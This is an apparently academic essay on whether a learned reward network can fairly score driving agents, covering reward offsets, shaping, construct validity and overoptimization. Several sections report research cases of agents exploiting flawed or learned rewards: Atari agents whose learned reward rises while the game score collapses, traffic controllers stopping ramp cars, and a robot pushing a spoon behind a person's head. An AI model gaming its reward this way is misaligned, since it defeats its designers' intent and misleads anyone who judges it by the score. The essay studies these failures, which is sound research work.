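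*Utility-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) treats γ as an expression of what the user values, since the task doesn't determine it. The paper proposes training policies for a range of discount factors and letting the user choose among them. This is a fair way to handle a real preference for speed, but reporting success and time separately is easier to understand. The case for a discounted score is weaker still in the steering study, because the controller held the car at 50 km/h and the task had no finish, so there was no quick success to reward.

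### Scale and offset

So far the reward has been known, but human judgements and behaviour only partly determine a learned reward. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe this as a central difficulty of inferring a reward from behaviour. Labels of +1 and −1 fix the scale and the zero point, but only because the researchers chose those numbers.

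Multiplying every reward by the same positive number is harmless. It multiplies all the scores by that number and leaves their order alone.

Adding a constant to every reward is more dangerous because longer drives collect it more often, so a positive constant favours them and a negative one favours shorter drives. Suppose one driver stays in the lane for 100 frames and then crashes, which ends the drive, while another drives for 1,000 frames and spends 600 of them in the lane. Their undiscounted returns are 100 and 200. If the evaluator subtracts 1 from every frame's reward, the returns become 0 and −800, and the driver who crashed ranks first, even though a good frame is still worth 2 points more than a bad one.

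Knox gives the general rule that adding the same constant to every reward leaves the best policies unchanged if all possible trajectories from each state have the same length. This condition holds for endless tasks and tasks with a fixed number of steps, but not for ordinary episodes that end in success or failure. Rewards learned from clips of equal length have no natural zero, so their sum over episodes of different lengths depends partly on an arbitrary constant.

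Average reward avoids the problem because an offset changes everyone's average by the same amount. But the driver who crashed has an average of 1.0 and the other driver only 0.2, so the driver who crashed scores higher whatever the offset. An evaluator therefore also needs to report crashes or completed distance.

An offset also rules out statements such as "this agent earned twice as much reward". An offset of 1 changes averages of 0.4 and 0.2 to 1.4 and 1.2, so the first is no longer twice the second. An offset doesn't change the difference between two averages, but a change of scale does. Neither changes the ratio of two differences, so an evaluator can still say that an agent closed half the gap between a beginner and an expert.

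### Potential-based shaping

Reward shaping means giving an agent extra reward as a hint, for example for getting closer to its lane. It speeds up learning but can also change which policy is best. Ng, Harada and Russell showed in 1999 that one form of shaping avoids this. The designer chooses a function Φ, called the potential, that gives each state a number. A move from state s to state s′ then earns the extra reward

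F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

To see why this is safe, add up the discounted extra rewards over a drive through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The terms γΦ(s₁) and γ²Φ(s₂) each appear once with a plus and once with a minus, so they cancel. The sum telescopes, and after T steps only γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀) remains. If γ is below 1 and the potential is bounded, the first term approaches zero as the drive gets longer. Shaping then changes the discounted return by −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the drive began. Two drivers who start in the same place gain or lose the same amount, so their ranking doesn't change.

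The last term can matter in a short episode. If a crash ends the drive, a high potential in that final state would reward crashing, so designers normally set the potential to zero wherever an episode ends. Knox also warns that people often overlook the assumptions behind the guarantee, such as the use of a table with a separate entry for every state.

The discount in the shaping term must also match the discount in the score. *Stochastic Dynamics on Persistence Diagram Space via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a simple case in which the reward at each step is the improvement in some quantity. These rewards add up to the total improvement when they are not discounted, but discounting gives early improvement more weight, so the intermediate values of the quantity no longer cancel exactly.

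A mismatch can reverse a ranking by average reward. Suppose the potential is 2 to the left of the centre of the lane and 0 to the right. One driver always stays left of the centre and averages 0.6, while another always stays right and averages 0.5. With γ at 0.9, shaping adds 0.9 × 2 − 2 = −0.2 to the first driver's reward on every step and nothing to the second's. The second driver now leads, with an average of 0.5 to the first driver's 0.4. Shaping would not change the order of their discounted returns from a shared starting point.

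Averaging over each driver's own states removes both the distortion caused by the start of the drive and the protection against this kind of shaping. The table shows which rankings are safe.

| Change to the reward | Average reward, long drive | Discounted return (γ = 0.9), same start, endless drive | Undiscounted return, drives of unequal length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiply by a positive number | Safe | Safe | Safe |
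| Add a constant | Safe | Safe | Can change |
| Add potential-based shaping with γ = 0.9 | Can change | Safe | Can change |

Shaping is common in driving research, usually without any such guarantee. Knox and colleagues found it in 13 of the 19 papers they reviewed. Examples include a reward for staying near the centre of the lane and a penalty for changing lanes. They examined eight of the 13 in detail. According to Knox's lecture, none of the eight used a recognised safe method or discussed whether the shaping was safe, and three of them reported performance as accumulated reward.

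Knox and colleagues recommend defining the true reward and the shaping reward separately and reporting both returns. This is straightforward when the reward is written by hand, but a network trained on human judgements outputs a single number. A person who prefers a clip because the car is heading back towards its lane may be responding partly to what will happen next, so the learned reward can include something like shaping, with no separate term for the evaluator to remove.

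## The assumption that the learned reward reflects good driving

The case that Hilleli and El-Yaniv make for their score in the preprint depends on the learned reward reflecting good driving. Written out in full, the argument has four premises, and any of them can fail while the others hold:

1. The quality of a drive is the sum of the quality of its moments.
2. The instructor's labels express what the evaluator means by good driving.
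3. The network reproduces those labels on frames it did not train on.
4. The network also reproduces them on the frames that the evaluated agent encounters.
5. Therefore a higher total means better driving.

In practice the premises hold only approximately. Some failures merely bring drivers' scores closer together, while others can put the worse driver first.

### Judging a drive moment by moment

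Adding up the reward from each moment suits lane-keeping because the skill consists of spending time in the lane. It also suits many ordinary faults, such as tailgating or driving on the grass, which an observer can recognize in an instant and which reflect worse driving the longer they last. Other kinds of driving are harder to judge this way.

Suppose a car weaves between the edges of its lane every two seconds. It is in the lane in every frame, so its average reward is 1, the same as for a car that drives straight. This is mostly because of the labels. The reward network received two images half a second apart, which is enough to show sideways movement, so an instructor could have labeled fast sideways movement as bad. But a single sideways movement may be a sensible correction, and an observer needs to see several seconds of driving to tell correcting from weaving.

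Suppose a driver brakes late but safely, a case the experiment did not cover because the steering agent could not brake. A car at 50 km/h stops in about 12 metres under hard braking and about 32 metres under gentle braking, so a driver who starts braking hard 15 metres from a stationary car will stop in time. But at 20 metres, still at full speed, she looks exactly like a driver who has not noticed the car ahead, so any judgement of that frame alone must give both drivers the same score. Later frames can separate them, because one driver stops and the other crashes, but only if the penalty for crashing is large enough. With labels of +1 and −1, a frame of crashing is penalised no more than a frame in the wrong lane.

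Finally, suppose a car leaves its lane for three seconds to avoid a wreck. Over 1,000 frames, those 30 bad frames lower its average from 1 to 0.94. A car that stays in the lane and hits the wreck could score higher, especially if the program then restarts the game. The instructor could mark the swerve as good while the wreck is visible, but once the car is alongside the wreck, a forward view may no longer show it. The frame would then look like any other departure from the lane, and the network would need information from earlier frames to tell them apart. Hilleli and El-Yaniv's road had no other vehicles, so this problem probably did not affect their score.

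### Whether every goal is a sum of rewards

Reinforcement learning researchers debate a general version of this premise called the reward hypothesis. Richard Sutton proposed that everything people mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximizing the expected sum of a numerical reward. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, notes that whether this is true depends on what "goals and purposes" means.

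*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) studies Markov rewards, which depend only on the current step and not on earlier history. It considers three ways to define a task: as a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, or a ranking of trajectories. For each definition, it proves that there are tasks that no Markov reward can express.

In one of their examples, an agent chooses between two actions in each of two states. Every policy is acceptable except the one that takes the second action in both states. Any reward that makes the three acceptable policies optimal also makes the bad one optimal. Similarly, a driving examiner might let a learner drift out of the lane at either of two bends, but fail a learner who does it at both. If the penalty for drifting is zero at each bend, the total penalty for drifting at both is also zero.

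Abel and colleagues note that a reward can express this task if the acceptable policies need not be equally good. A small penalty for each drift ranks the learner who drifts twice last, but it also ranks a learner who drifts once below one who never drifts, although the examiner considers them equal.

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, started from preferences between whole histories and asked what conditions these preferences must satisfy. They took four conditions from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theory of rational choice:

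- Completeness: the judge has a view on every pair of options, even if that view is indifference.
- Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- Independence: a preference for A over B survives when the same chance of C accompanies both.
- Continuity: if B ranks between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.

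If preferences satisfy all four conditions, a utility function u can represent them. An evaluator can then reward each step by the change in utility it causes, u(after) − u(before), and these rewards add up to the change in utility over the whole drive. A sum of rewards can therefore always represent these preferences, provided that the reward for a step can depend on everything that happened before it.

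A Markov reward requires a fifth condition, which Bowling and colleagues call temporal γ-indifference. Without discounting, it requires that when a coin toss decides which of two continuations of a drive will happen, the judge doesn't care which of them begins with a given extra step. Suppose the extra step is a swerve out of the lane, and one continuation passes a wreck while the other follows an empty road. A judge who forgives the swerve only before the wreck violates the condition. But if the wreck is already visible during the swerve, the two swerves are different steps and can earn different rewards.

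Completeness can also be disputed. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) argues that accepting the reward hypothesis rules out goals whose values are incomparable or have no common scale. A judge may have no view on whether a quick, rough overtaking manoeuvre is better than a slow, considerate one, but a summed reward will rank them.

The two sets of results are compatible, although Bowling and colleagues criticise defining goals through behaviour. They note that in one type of counterexample from Abel and colleagues, the agent could achieve its goal only by experiencing outcomes that cannot happen. The main lesson for an evaluator is that a sum of rewards can express far more than lane-keeping if the reward depends on enough of the past. However, such a reward is hard to learn, because the number of possible histories grows rapidly with their length. The premise is therefore safest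 in tasks where the current picture shows everything that matters.

### What the labels express

For the lane task, the premise about labels is strong, because anyone who looks at the frames can check most of the labels.

But the preprint's claim covers good driving "with or without lane constraints", which is much broader and depends on the judge's standards. Muslimani, Du and colleagues demonstrated this in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026), using the racing game *Gran Turismo 7*, which they chose because driving preferences are "inherently subjective". They collected 79 races and ordered 118 pairs from aggressive to timid, using collisions, time off the track and similar signs, then learned one reward for aggressive driving and another for timid driving.

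The aggressive reward gave overtaking a weight of 2.7 and had almost no penalty for collisions. The timid reward gave overtaking no weight and had a collision penalty of 2.4. Agents trained on the aggressive reward finished in better positions but had more collisions and spent more time off the track than those trained on the timid one. A high total under either reward shows good driving only to someone who shares the preference behind it. Muslimani and colleagues chose the two styles in advance, so their experiment does not show how much real judges disagree.

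The same person can also apply different standards at different times. Abel and colleagues cite research by MacGlashan and others, which found that the rewards people give tend to depend on a learner's whole policy, not just its current state. For example, an instructor might praise a beginner for a wobbly turn that she would mark as bad in an expert. A fixed rule about lane position largely prevents this, but a general instruction to reward good driving would not.

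### Comparing clips by regret

When people compare clips, they may not be adding up rewards at all. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, propose that people compare regret, which for a clip means how much its decisions reduce the best achievable return. If V*(s) is the best return achievable from state s, and chance plays no part, then

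regret = V*(start) − (sum of rewards + V*(end)).

Knox and colleagues illustrate this with two clips of a fast car near a brick wall. In the first, the car is heading for the wall but has not hit it when the clip ends. In the second, it escapes a likely crash with a scrape. Suppose a safe position is worth 10, a position just before an unavoidable crash is worth −40, and a scrape costs 1. The first clip has a reward sum of 0 and a regret of 10 − (0 − 40) = 50. The second has a reward sum of −1, but its starting position is worth 9 because the best available outcome included the scrape, so its regret is 9 − (−1 + 10) = 0. The first clip therefore has the higher reward sum, but the second has the lower regret, and Knox and colleagues suspect that most people would prefer the second.

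The researchers tested the idea with a delivery van on a 10-by-10 grid. The van earned 50 for reaching its destination, and lost 50 for hitting a sheep and a small amount for most moves. They taught online workers these values as dollar amounts and had them play the game, then asked each to compare 40 to 50 pairs of clips. After excluding people who seemed to misunderstand the task, they had 1,812 preferences from 50 people.

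Regret predicted these preferences modestly better than summed reward did. The average loss, which is lower for better predictions, was 0.57 for regret, 0.62 for summed reward and 0.69 for guessing. The regret model therefore typically gave the person's actual choice a probability of about 57 percent, compared with 54 percent for summed reward and 50 percent for guessing. Both models leave much of people's behaviour unexplained. The regret model also assumes that people can recognise good decisions, which non-experts are less likely to do.

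If people do judge by regret, a reward function fitted with the usual formula approximates the optimal advantage rather than the reward. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) shows this. The optimal advantage measures how an action compares with the best one available. It is zero for the best action in each state and negative for every worse action, so its sum over a drive is the negative of that drive's regret.

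Such a sum could be a good measure of skill. It scores decisions, so a driver does not lose points for a bad starting position or bad luck. If there is no randomness, and two drives start in the same state and continue until the task ends, it ranks them in the same order as summed reward.

The problem is again the arbitrary constant in a reward learned from comparisons. Suppose this reward is +0.1 for the best action in every state instead of 0. A driver who makes no mistakes then scores 100 over 1,000 steps but only 20 over 200 steps, although the regret is zero in both cases. Knox and colleagues found that this kind of error can also make an agent seek or avoid the end of a task for no good reason. They reduced the error, but did not eliminate it, by including steps with zero reward after the end of the task.

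They conclude that mistaking advantage for reward does not ruin training on average, though they warn against relying on this. The mistake is more serious for a score, because an agent can choose the best action in every state even when its total is badly wrong. This concern applies to scores learned from comparisons of clips, such as the comparisons Christiano and colleagues collected, but not directly to the steering score, because its instructor labelled single moments.

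### Errors on held-out frames

The evidence for the third premise is the reward network's 97 percent validation accuracy. Whether the 3 percent it gets wrong matters depends mainly on where those errors occur.

Suppose the network gives the wrong sign with probability e, independently on each frame and equally often in both directions. A frame with a true label of +1 then has an expected output of (1 − e) − e = 1 − 2e, and a frame with a true label of −1 has an expected output of −(1 − 2e). The expected average over a drive is therefore

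measured average = (1 − 2e) × true average.

An error rate of 3 percent multiplies every average by 0.94. The network trained on a fifth of the labels has an error rate of 34 percent, which multiplies every average by 0.32. The better driver still has the higher expected score as long as the error rate e is below one half.

The ranking also stays the same if the network makes more mistakes in one direction than the other. If it misreads a share a of the out-of-lane frames and a share b of the in-lane frames, the measured average is (1 − a − b) times the true average, plus a − b. The same formula applies to every driver, so their order doesn't change as long as a + b is below 1.

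Random errors make small differences harder to detect. At an error rate of 34 percent, a true gap of 0.2 between two drivers shrinks to 0.064, and an evaluator would need about 13 times as many independent frames to detect it with the same confidence.

Errors tied to particular states are more serious. Suppose driver A spends 80 percent of the time in the correct lane and driver B spends 70 percent. On one shaded stretch of road, the network misclassifies the neighbouring lane as the correct one, and B spends 15 percent of all frames there. B's measured share rises to 85 percent.

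| | True average | 3% random errors | 34% random errors | Errors on the shaded stretch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driver A | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.19 | 0.60 |
| Driver B | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.13 | 0.70 |

A classifier with 97 percent validation accuracy could be making either kind of error. To tell them apart, an evaluator would have to break the errors down by location, lane and lighting, or look at the misclassified frames.

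The same distinction applies to mistakes in the human labels. Muslimani and colleagues developed a way to train rewards using an agreement coefficient, which measures how often the reward and the person order pairs the same way. They prove that, in an idealised limit, random mistakes do not change the best-fitting reward if each pair is less than 50% likely to be mislabelled. This likelihood can vary between pairs, so the result still holds if people make more mistakes when two drives are similar. But if most people would misjudge a certain kind of drive, more labels would only reinforce the mistake.

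### The states the agent visits

Validation accuracy measures performance on the frames in the validation set. An agent's score depends on the frames the agent encounters, which may be very different. Researchers call this difference distribution shift.

Suppose 1 percent of the labelled frames show the car at a steep angle to the road, and the network is wrong on half of these frames and 2.5 percent of the others. Its overall error rate is about 3 percent. If an agent spends 30 percent of its time at steep angles, the same network would have an error rate of 0.3 × 50 + 0.7 × 2.5, or about 17 percent, on the frames from that agent's driving.

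The steering study had some protection against this, because the labelled frames came from the track where the agent later trained. But the agent processed more than a hundred times as many frames as the instructor labelled, and it changed its driving as it learned, possibly in ways that exploited the network's mistakes.

An evaluator can test this premise with fairly little work. If the instructor labels 400 frames spread across the finished agent's drives and disagrees with the network on 12, the network's error rate on those drives is probably no more than about 5 percent. The same labels also directly measure how often the agent is in the lane, to within about four percentage points if that share is about 80 percent.

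Such a check supports a limited form of the conclusion. If the network outputs only +1 and −1 and is wrong on at most 3 percent of each driver's own frames, each driver's average is off by at most 0.06. Two drivers whose measured averages differ by more than 0.12 are then correctly ranked by time spent in the lane, whatever pattern the errors follow. To call the higher-ranked driver better, the evaluator must also assume that the drivers are similar in everything the labels don't cover, such as smoothness.

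### Construct validity

Psychologists face the same problem, since they can't check a test of intelligence or anxiety against a directly observed true value. In *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (1955), Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl proposed checking such tests against the predictions of a theory of the trait. An anxiety test, for example, should give higher scores before an operation than after a holiday. No single result establishes construct validity, which is the degree to which a test measures the concept it is meant to measure.

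Abigail Jacobs and Hanna Wallach applied this framework to machine learning in *Measurement and Fairness* (2021). They discuss quantities that systems must infer from other data because nobody can observe them directly, such as a defendant's risk of reoffending. They separate reliability (whether repeated measurements agree) from validity. A bathroom scale that always reads five kilos too high is reliable but not valid, because it gives the wrong weight.

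*Disentangled Skill Representations for Predictive Human Modeling* (Schrum, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026), a study of human racing drivers, shows what such tests can look like. It distinguishes skill, which persists, from performance, which varies with fatigue or risk-taking. The researchers recorded 1,545 simulator laps by 95 people and summarised each person's skill as a list of numbers. They also used 74 swings by 13 baseball players, supplemented with synthetic players.

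The participants received no coaching during data collection, so their skill should have stayed about the same. The researchers compared the summaries of each person's skill across repeated trials and found a test-retest similarity of 0.995 in racing and 1.000 in baseball. These scores are less impressive than they sound. A measure that gave everyone the same numbers would also be perfectly stable, and this method favours stability by design because it assigns each person a single summary across all trials.

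For this reason, they also tested whether the measure separated skill groups. They used the silhouette score, which runs from −1 to 1 and is high when people lie close to their own group and far from the others. The measure scored 0.72 in racing, but three of the alternatives they tested scored slightly higher, and the best scored 0.77. They did not report a score for baseball because the players had no skill-group labels.

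The strongest evidence for this assumption comes from a professional driving coach who rated 22 people whose data the researchers had not used to train the model. The coach's ranking correlated with the researchers' ranking at 0.81, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.56 to 0.94. The researchers did not use the coach's ratings in training, so the model could not have learned to copy them.

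The steering score has weaker support on each of these points:

| Test | Racing skill measure | Steering score |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated measurement of the same driver | Similarity of 0.995 | No repeat test of a finished agent |
| Separation of skill groups | Silhouette score of 0.72 | Higher for the lane-trained agent than for the imitation policy, which never learned the lane rule |
| Agreement with an expert | Correlation of 0.81 with a coach | No expert ratings of whole drives |
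| Agreement with another measure | Improved predictions of coaching instructions | Agreed with accident counts on the safety network's benefit, but not clearly on the other agents' late ranking |
| Performance on a different track | Error in predicting a driver's path rose from 2.75 to 6.37 | Lane reward used on one track only |

Hilleli and El-Yaniv could have asked beginners and experienced drivers to keep to the designated lane, then scored both groups with the reward network. On an empty road at 50 km/h, both groups might well have scored close to 1. That result would have supported using the score to measure lane-keeping, but not driving skill.

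## What happens when an agent is trained on the reward that scores it

A reward network that ranks human drivers correctly may still misjudge an agent that trained on it. Human drivers never see the network's output, so they cannot exploit its mistakes. The steering agent drove for 3.5 million frames while a training algorithm pushed it towards whatever the network rewarded, including any driving rewarded by mistake.

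It is circular to use one learned reward as both the training target and the measure of success, because any training algorithm that works will raise that reward. The score will therefore rise whether the car is learning to drive well or to reach places that the network rewards by mistake.

### How the best score can go to the worst driver

In a hypothetical example, a reward network misclassifies the paved shoulder as the designated lane. Shoulder frames make up 1 percent of the labelled data, and the network classifies all other frames correctly, so its accuracy is 99 percent. An evaluator saves the agent at three points in training and records 1,000 frames of driving each time. The reference reward is +1 in the lane and −1 elsewhere. The learned reward is the same except that it also gives +1 on the shoulder.

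| | Frames in the lane | Frames on the shoulder | Other frames | Reference return | Learned return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early agent | 600 | 0 | 400 | 200 | 200 |
| Middle agent | 800 | 20 | 180 | 600 | 640 |
| Late agent | 500 | 450 | 50 | 0 | 900 |

The learned return rises throughout training, even though the late agent spends less time in the lane than the early one. The training curve therefore looks healthy, and an evaluator who picks the agent with the highest learned return gets the late one.

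If the network wrongly rewards driving on the shoulder, the agent can exploit the mistake without understanding it. It drifts there by chance, collects reward and becomes more likely to go back. Wrongly penalising part of the lane affects the score less, because the agent learns to avoid that part and so meets the mistake less often. The mistakes left in a trained agent's score are therefore mostly overestimates.

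This is an example of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure becomes less reliable once people start aiming at it. Machine learning researchers call the resulting harm overoptimization. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) defines it strictly, as the range in which raising the learned reward lowers the true one. The example agent improves until the middle of training and, by that definition, overoptimizes afterwards.

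The effect has a mild form and a severe form, which Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, describe using an existing classification of Goodhart effects. In the mild form, the learned score is the true score plus independent noise. The winner of any contest then probably had some lucky noise, so its score is too high. If both parts follow normal distributions and the noise has mean zero, an agent that scores x above average is, on average, truly better by

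x × Var(true) / (Var(true) + Var(noise)).

If the variance of the noise is a quarter of the variance of the true scores, an agent that leads by 1 point has an expected true lead of 0.8 points. The agent with the higher score is still better on average, much as independent label noise shrank the gaps between drivers without changing their order.

In the severe form, training takes the agent into situations unlike the labelled ones, where the learned reward no longer tracks the true one. True performance can then fall while the score rises, as it does for the late agent in the table. Gao and colleagues expect this form to be the main cause of the falls in their experiments, although they note that noise with a less convenient distribution could also cause a fall.

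### Frozen rewards in Atari games

Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) tested this directly in nine games in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*. Their agents never saw the game score and learned instead from human demonstrations and from comparisons of clips lasting about 1.7 seconds. The reward network kept learning from new comparisons throughout training. In most runs a program judged the comparisons using the real score, so the labels contained no human mistakes.

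The researchers then took the reward network from the best run of each game, froze it and trained a new agent on it from scratch. Although the new agent had a finished reward from the first step, it did not do significantly better than the original method in any of the nine games, and it did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. In the runs plotted for these three games, the frozen network's reward kept rising while the game score collapsed.

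Anyone who had only the learned reward would have reported these three failures as successes. But the other six games did not show this collapse, so a frozen reward does not always cause it, even after 50 million steps.

The frozen networks had looked reasonable beforehand. When Ibarz and colleagues compared learned and true reward over stretches of 25 and 1,000 steps, the two generally agreed, especially over the longer stretches. They attribute the loopholes to the weaker agreement over short stretches, which an agent can exploit in games where the timing of a reward matters. For example, if a network gives its reward slightly before the agent picks up an object, the agent may be able to collect that reward repeatedly without ever picking up the object.

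The steering study also used a frozen reward, because the instructor finished labelling before reinforcement learning began. Its agent trained for about a fourteenth as many steps and could only steer, which gave it less opportunity to find loopholes. The Atari results show a real risk that the steering agent exploited its reward, but they don't establish that it did.

### Gradual decline and sudden failure

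Gao and colleagues measured how performance changes as training continues. They worked with language models, for which human judgements are also the usual source of reward. Collecting enough human judgements would have been too expensive, so they used a large "gold" reward model in place of humans and treated its scores as true by definition. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these labels and then used the smaller models' scores as training targets.

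They measured the amount of optimization by how far a model's behaviour had moved from its starting point. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions, and d is its square root. If the gold score starts at zero, it follows

R(d) = d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning, and

R(d) = d(α − βd) for best-of-n sampling.

In best-of-n sampling, the model writes n answers and the one with the highest learned reward is selected, without further training. The coefficient α mainly controls the early gains, and β mainly controls how quickly they turn into losses. Gao and colleagues attribute β mostly to the severe form of Goodhart's law.

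Setting the derivative to zero gives the peak. For best-of-n sampling, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance. For reinforcement learning, it peaks at log d = α/β − 1 and returns to zero at about 2.7 times the peak distance. With either method, optimizing past the point where the score returns to zero makes the model worse than it was before training.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, then successfully used it to predict results up to n = 60,000. Larger reward models had a smaller β, so their gold scores peaked higher. More labels also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the reward models barely did better than chance. The effect of label count was less regular than that of model size, and *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* notes that Gao and colleagues identified no explicit law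 for it.

The exact shape of the curve is less certain than the rise and fall. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) finds that the reinforcement learning formula works well for language models trained directly on preferences, without a separate reward model, but a simple quadratic in d fits about equally well. Neither paper gives values of α and β for a driving agent, and an evaluator could estimate them only with a trusted reference score.

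The decline can be abrupt. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, trained agents on nine deliberately flawed rewards in simulations of traffic, an epidemic and blood glucose control, and in the Atari game Riverraid. Most of the comparisons varied the size of the agent's network. As the networks grew, the true reward fell for five of the nine flawed rewards, and for four of those it dropped abruptly once the network reached a certain size. Because the flawed rewards were written by hand, the experiments show what agents do with a flawed reward but not how often learning a reward produces a flawed one.

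Three of the four abrupt drops happened in traffic-control tasks. In one, a program controlled cars joining a highway from a ramp. The true aim was to shorten the average journey time, but the agent's reward was the average speed of all the cars. Small networks learned to merge the cars, which slowed the highway traffic slightly. Larger networks stopped the cars on the ramp so that the more numerous highway cars could drive at full speed. This raised the average speed, but it also raised the average journey time because the cars on the ramp never reached their destinations.

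An evaluator who had checked the small agents would have found nothing wrong with average speed as a measure. Checking that the flawed and true rewards are correlated is not a reliable safeguard either. The correlation was negative in this traffic case, but Pan and colleagues also found failures where the two rewards were clearly positively correlated across drives.

The two studies disagree about the effect of larger agents. Gao and colleagues found that a policy with 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same distance as one with 1.2 billion, which suggests that larger agents don't make the problem worse. But they compared only two sizes, and both policies had already learned to imitate human answers, which may have kept them from behaving strangely.

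### Accurate rewards that prefer the worse agent

High accuracy on test data does little to ensure that an agent trained on a learned reward will perform well. Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, trained reward networks for three simulated robot tasks: reaching a target, feeding a person with a spoon and scratching an itch. The networks learned from 52,326 comparisons, all labelled correctly according to a known true reward. For each task, the researchers trained one agent on the learned reward and another on the true reward, then scored both agents with both rewards.

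| | Reaching | Feeding | Scratching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on test comparisons | 96.6% | 97.6% | 92.8% |
| Learned return, agent trained on learned reward | 45.0 | 277.2 | 16.6 |
| Learned return, agent trained on true reward | 3.4 | 124.0 | 10.3 |
| True return, agent trained on learned reward | −42.7 | −27.4 | −47.2 |
| True return, agent trained on true reward | −5.6 | 128.9 | 248.4 |
| Success, agent trained on learned reward | 10% | 60% | 1% |
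| Success, agent trained on true reward | 83% | 99% | 97% |

In all three tasks, the learned return ranks the wrong agent first. This is the strongest evidence against using such a score to compare an agent with its rivals, because each task included a good rival that the score ranked lower.

This happened because the networks relied on incidental features of the data. In nearly all the feeding examples, the spoon approached the mouth from the front, so the network learned to reward a lower value of the spoon's position minus the mouth's instead of a smaller distance between them. The two are equivalent until the spoon reaches the mouth. Beyond that point the learned reward kept rising, so the robot moved the spoon towards the back of the person's head.

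In the reaching task, fast arm movement happened to coincide with slightly higher reward in the training data, so the network gave speed a small positive weight. This weight hardly affected the reward for ordinary movements, but the trained agent folded its arm and spun it so fast that the small weight produced a large reward.

In one of their other experiments, a simulated judge made occasional mistakes. Test accuracy stayed high, but the resulting agents got much worse. So random labelling mistakes may preserve the ranking of a fixed group of drivers but can still leave loopholes for an agent in training. In another feeding experiment, the researchers hid the position of the food from the reward network. The agent trained on that reward moved the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food, and it succeeded in 4 percent of attempts. An agent with the same limited view, trained on the true reward,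 succeeded in 99 percent. A reward network given only a view of the road ahead has a similar problem with anything beside or behind the car.

Not every learned reward failed. HalfCheetah is a simulated robot whose true reward depends almost entirely on forward speed, which the network had direct access to. With 7,140 comparisons, the learned reward scored the two agents about equally, and with 52,326 it correctly gave the agent trained on the true reward a higher score. Simple tasks may therefore be safer, although lane-keeping is also simple and the steering network had to infer the car's position from pixels.

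More recent work on racing is more encouraging. The *Gran Turismo 7* agents that Muslimani and colleagues trained did drive in the intended styles. Their learned rewards put weights on named events, which probably made them less likely to depend on incidental features than rewards learned from images. The researchers could also confirm the result without those rewards, by counting collisions and recording finishing positions.

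### When a learned reward is safe to maximize

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked when a substitute reward can never mislead. They call two rewards hackable if the rewards rank at least one pair of policies in opposite orders. If no such pair exists, the rewards are unhackable, and a policy that does better by one can never do worse by the other.

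One example is a robot that cleans a house with three equally important rooms. If the substitute reward counts only the attic and the bedroom, it never ranks a worse result above a better one. If it counts only the attic, it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning both other rooms, even though cleaning two rooms is better. In examples like this, an omission is harmless if everything left out matters no more, taken together, than any single thing that remains. A lane reward fails this test as a measure of driving in general because it omits collisions, smoothness and consideration for other drivers.

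Their main theorem covers environments with finitely many states and actions, and rewards that depend only on the current step. In these environments, if an agent can vary its behaviour continuously, for example by taking each action slightly more or less often, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank all policies in the same order or one of them gives every policy the same return.

A policy's return is a weighted sum in which each combination of state and action contributes its reward multiplied by how often the policy visits it, with later visits discounted. If two rewards differ in more than scale and offset, they weight some visits in different proportions. A small change in behaviour can then replace one kind of visit with another, so that one return rises and the other falls. Skalse and colleagues show that this problem remains even among policies that score close to the maximum.

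An evaluator who compares five finished agents is in a better position, because five policies are a finite set. For finite sets, Skalse and colleagues state that there is always an unhackable reward that differs from the true one in a useful way, such as by treating two agents as tied. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects a condition of this theorem, which requires that the policies' visit counts do not all lie on one line. The visit counts of two policies always lie on a line, and a reward that distinguishes the two can only agree with the true ranking or reverse it. The theorem establishes only that a suitable reward exists, not that training on labels will find it.

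Saying that a reward is hackable is a much weaker claim than saying that an agent has hacked it. The misleading pair might consist of policies that no agent would ever learn, and Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is arguably too strict. They also write that reward hacking has usually been avoidable in practice so far. They advise using a learned reward to train a policy in a controlled setting, then validating the policy before deploying it. That validation would have to rely on something other than a high learned reward.

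Low error on the training data does not guarantee a good agent. Let ε be the learned reward's average error per frame on data like the labelled data, and let C be the largest factor by which a policy visits any kind of frame more often than it appears in that data. The policy's average learned reward is then wrong by at most C × ε, which can be large even when ε is small.

An agent's regret is how far it falls short of the best achievable performance under the reference reward. If an agent maximizes the learned reward, and C applies to both this agent and the best policy, its regret per frame is at most 2Cε, because the learned reward can overestimate the agent's performance by up to Cε and underestimate the best policy's by up to Cε.

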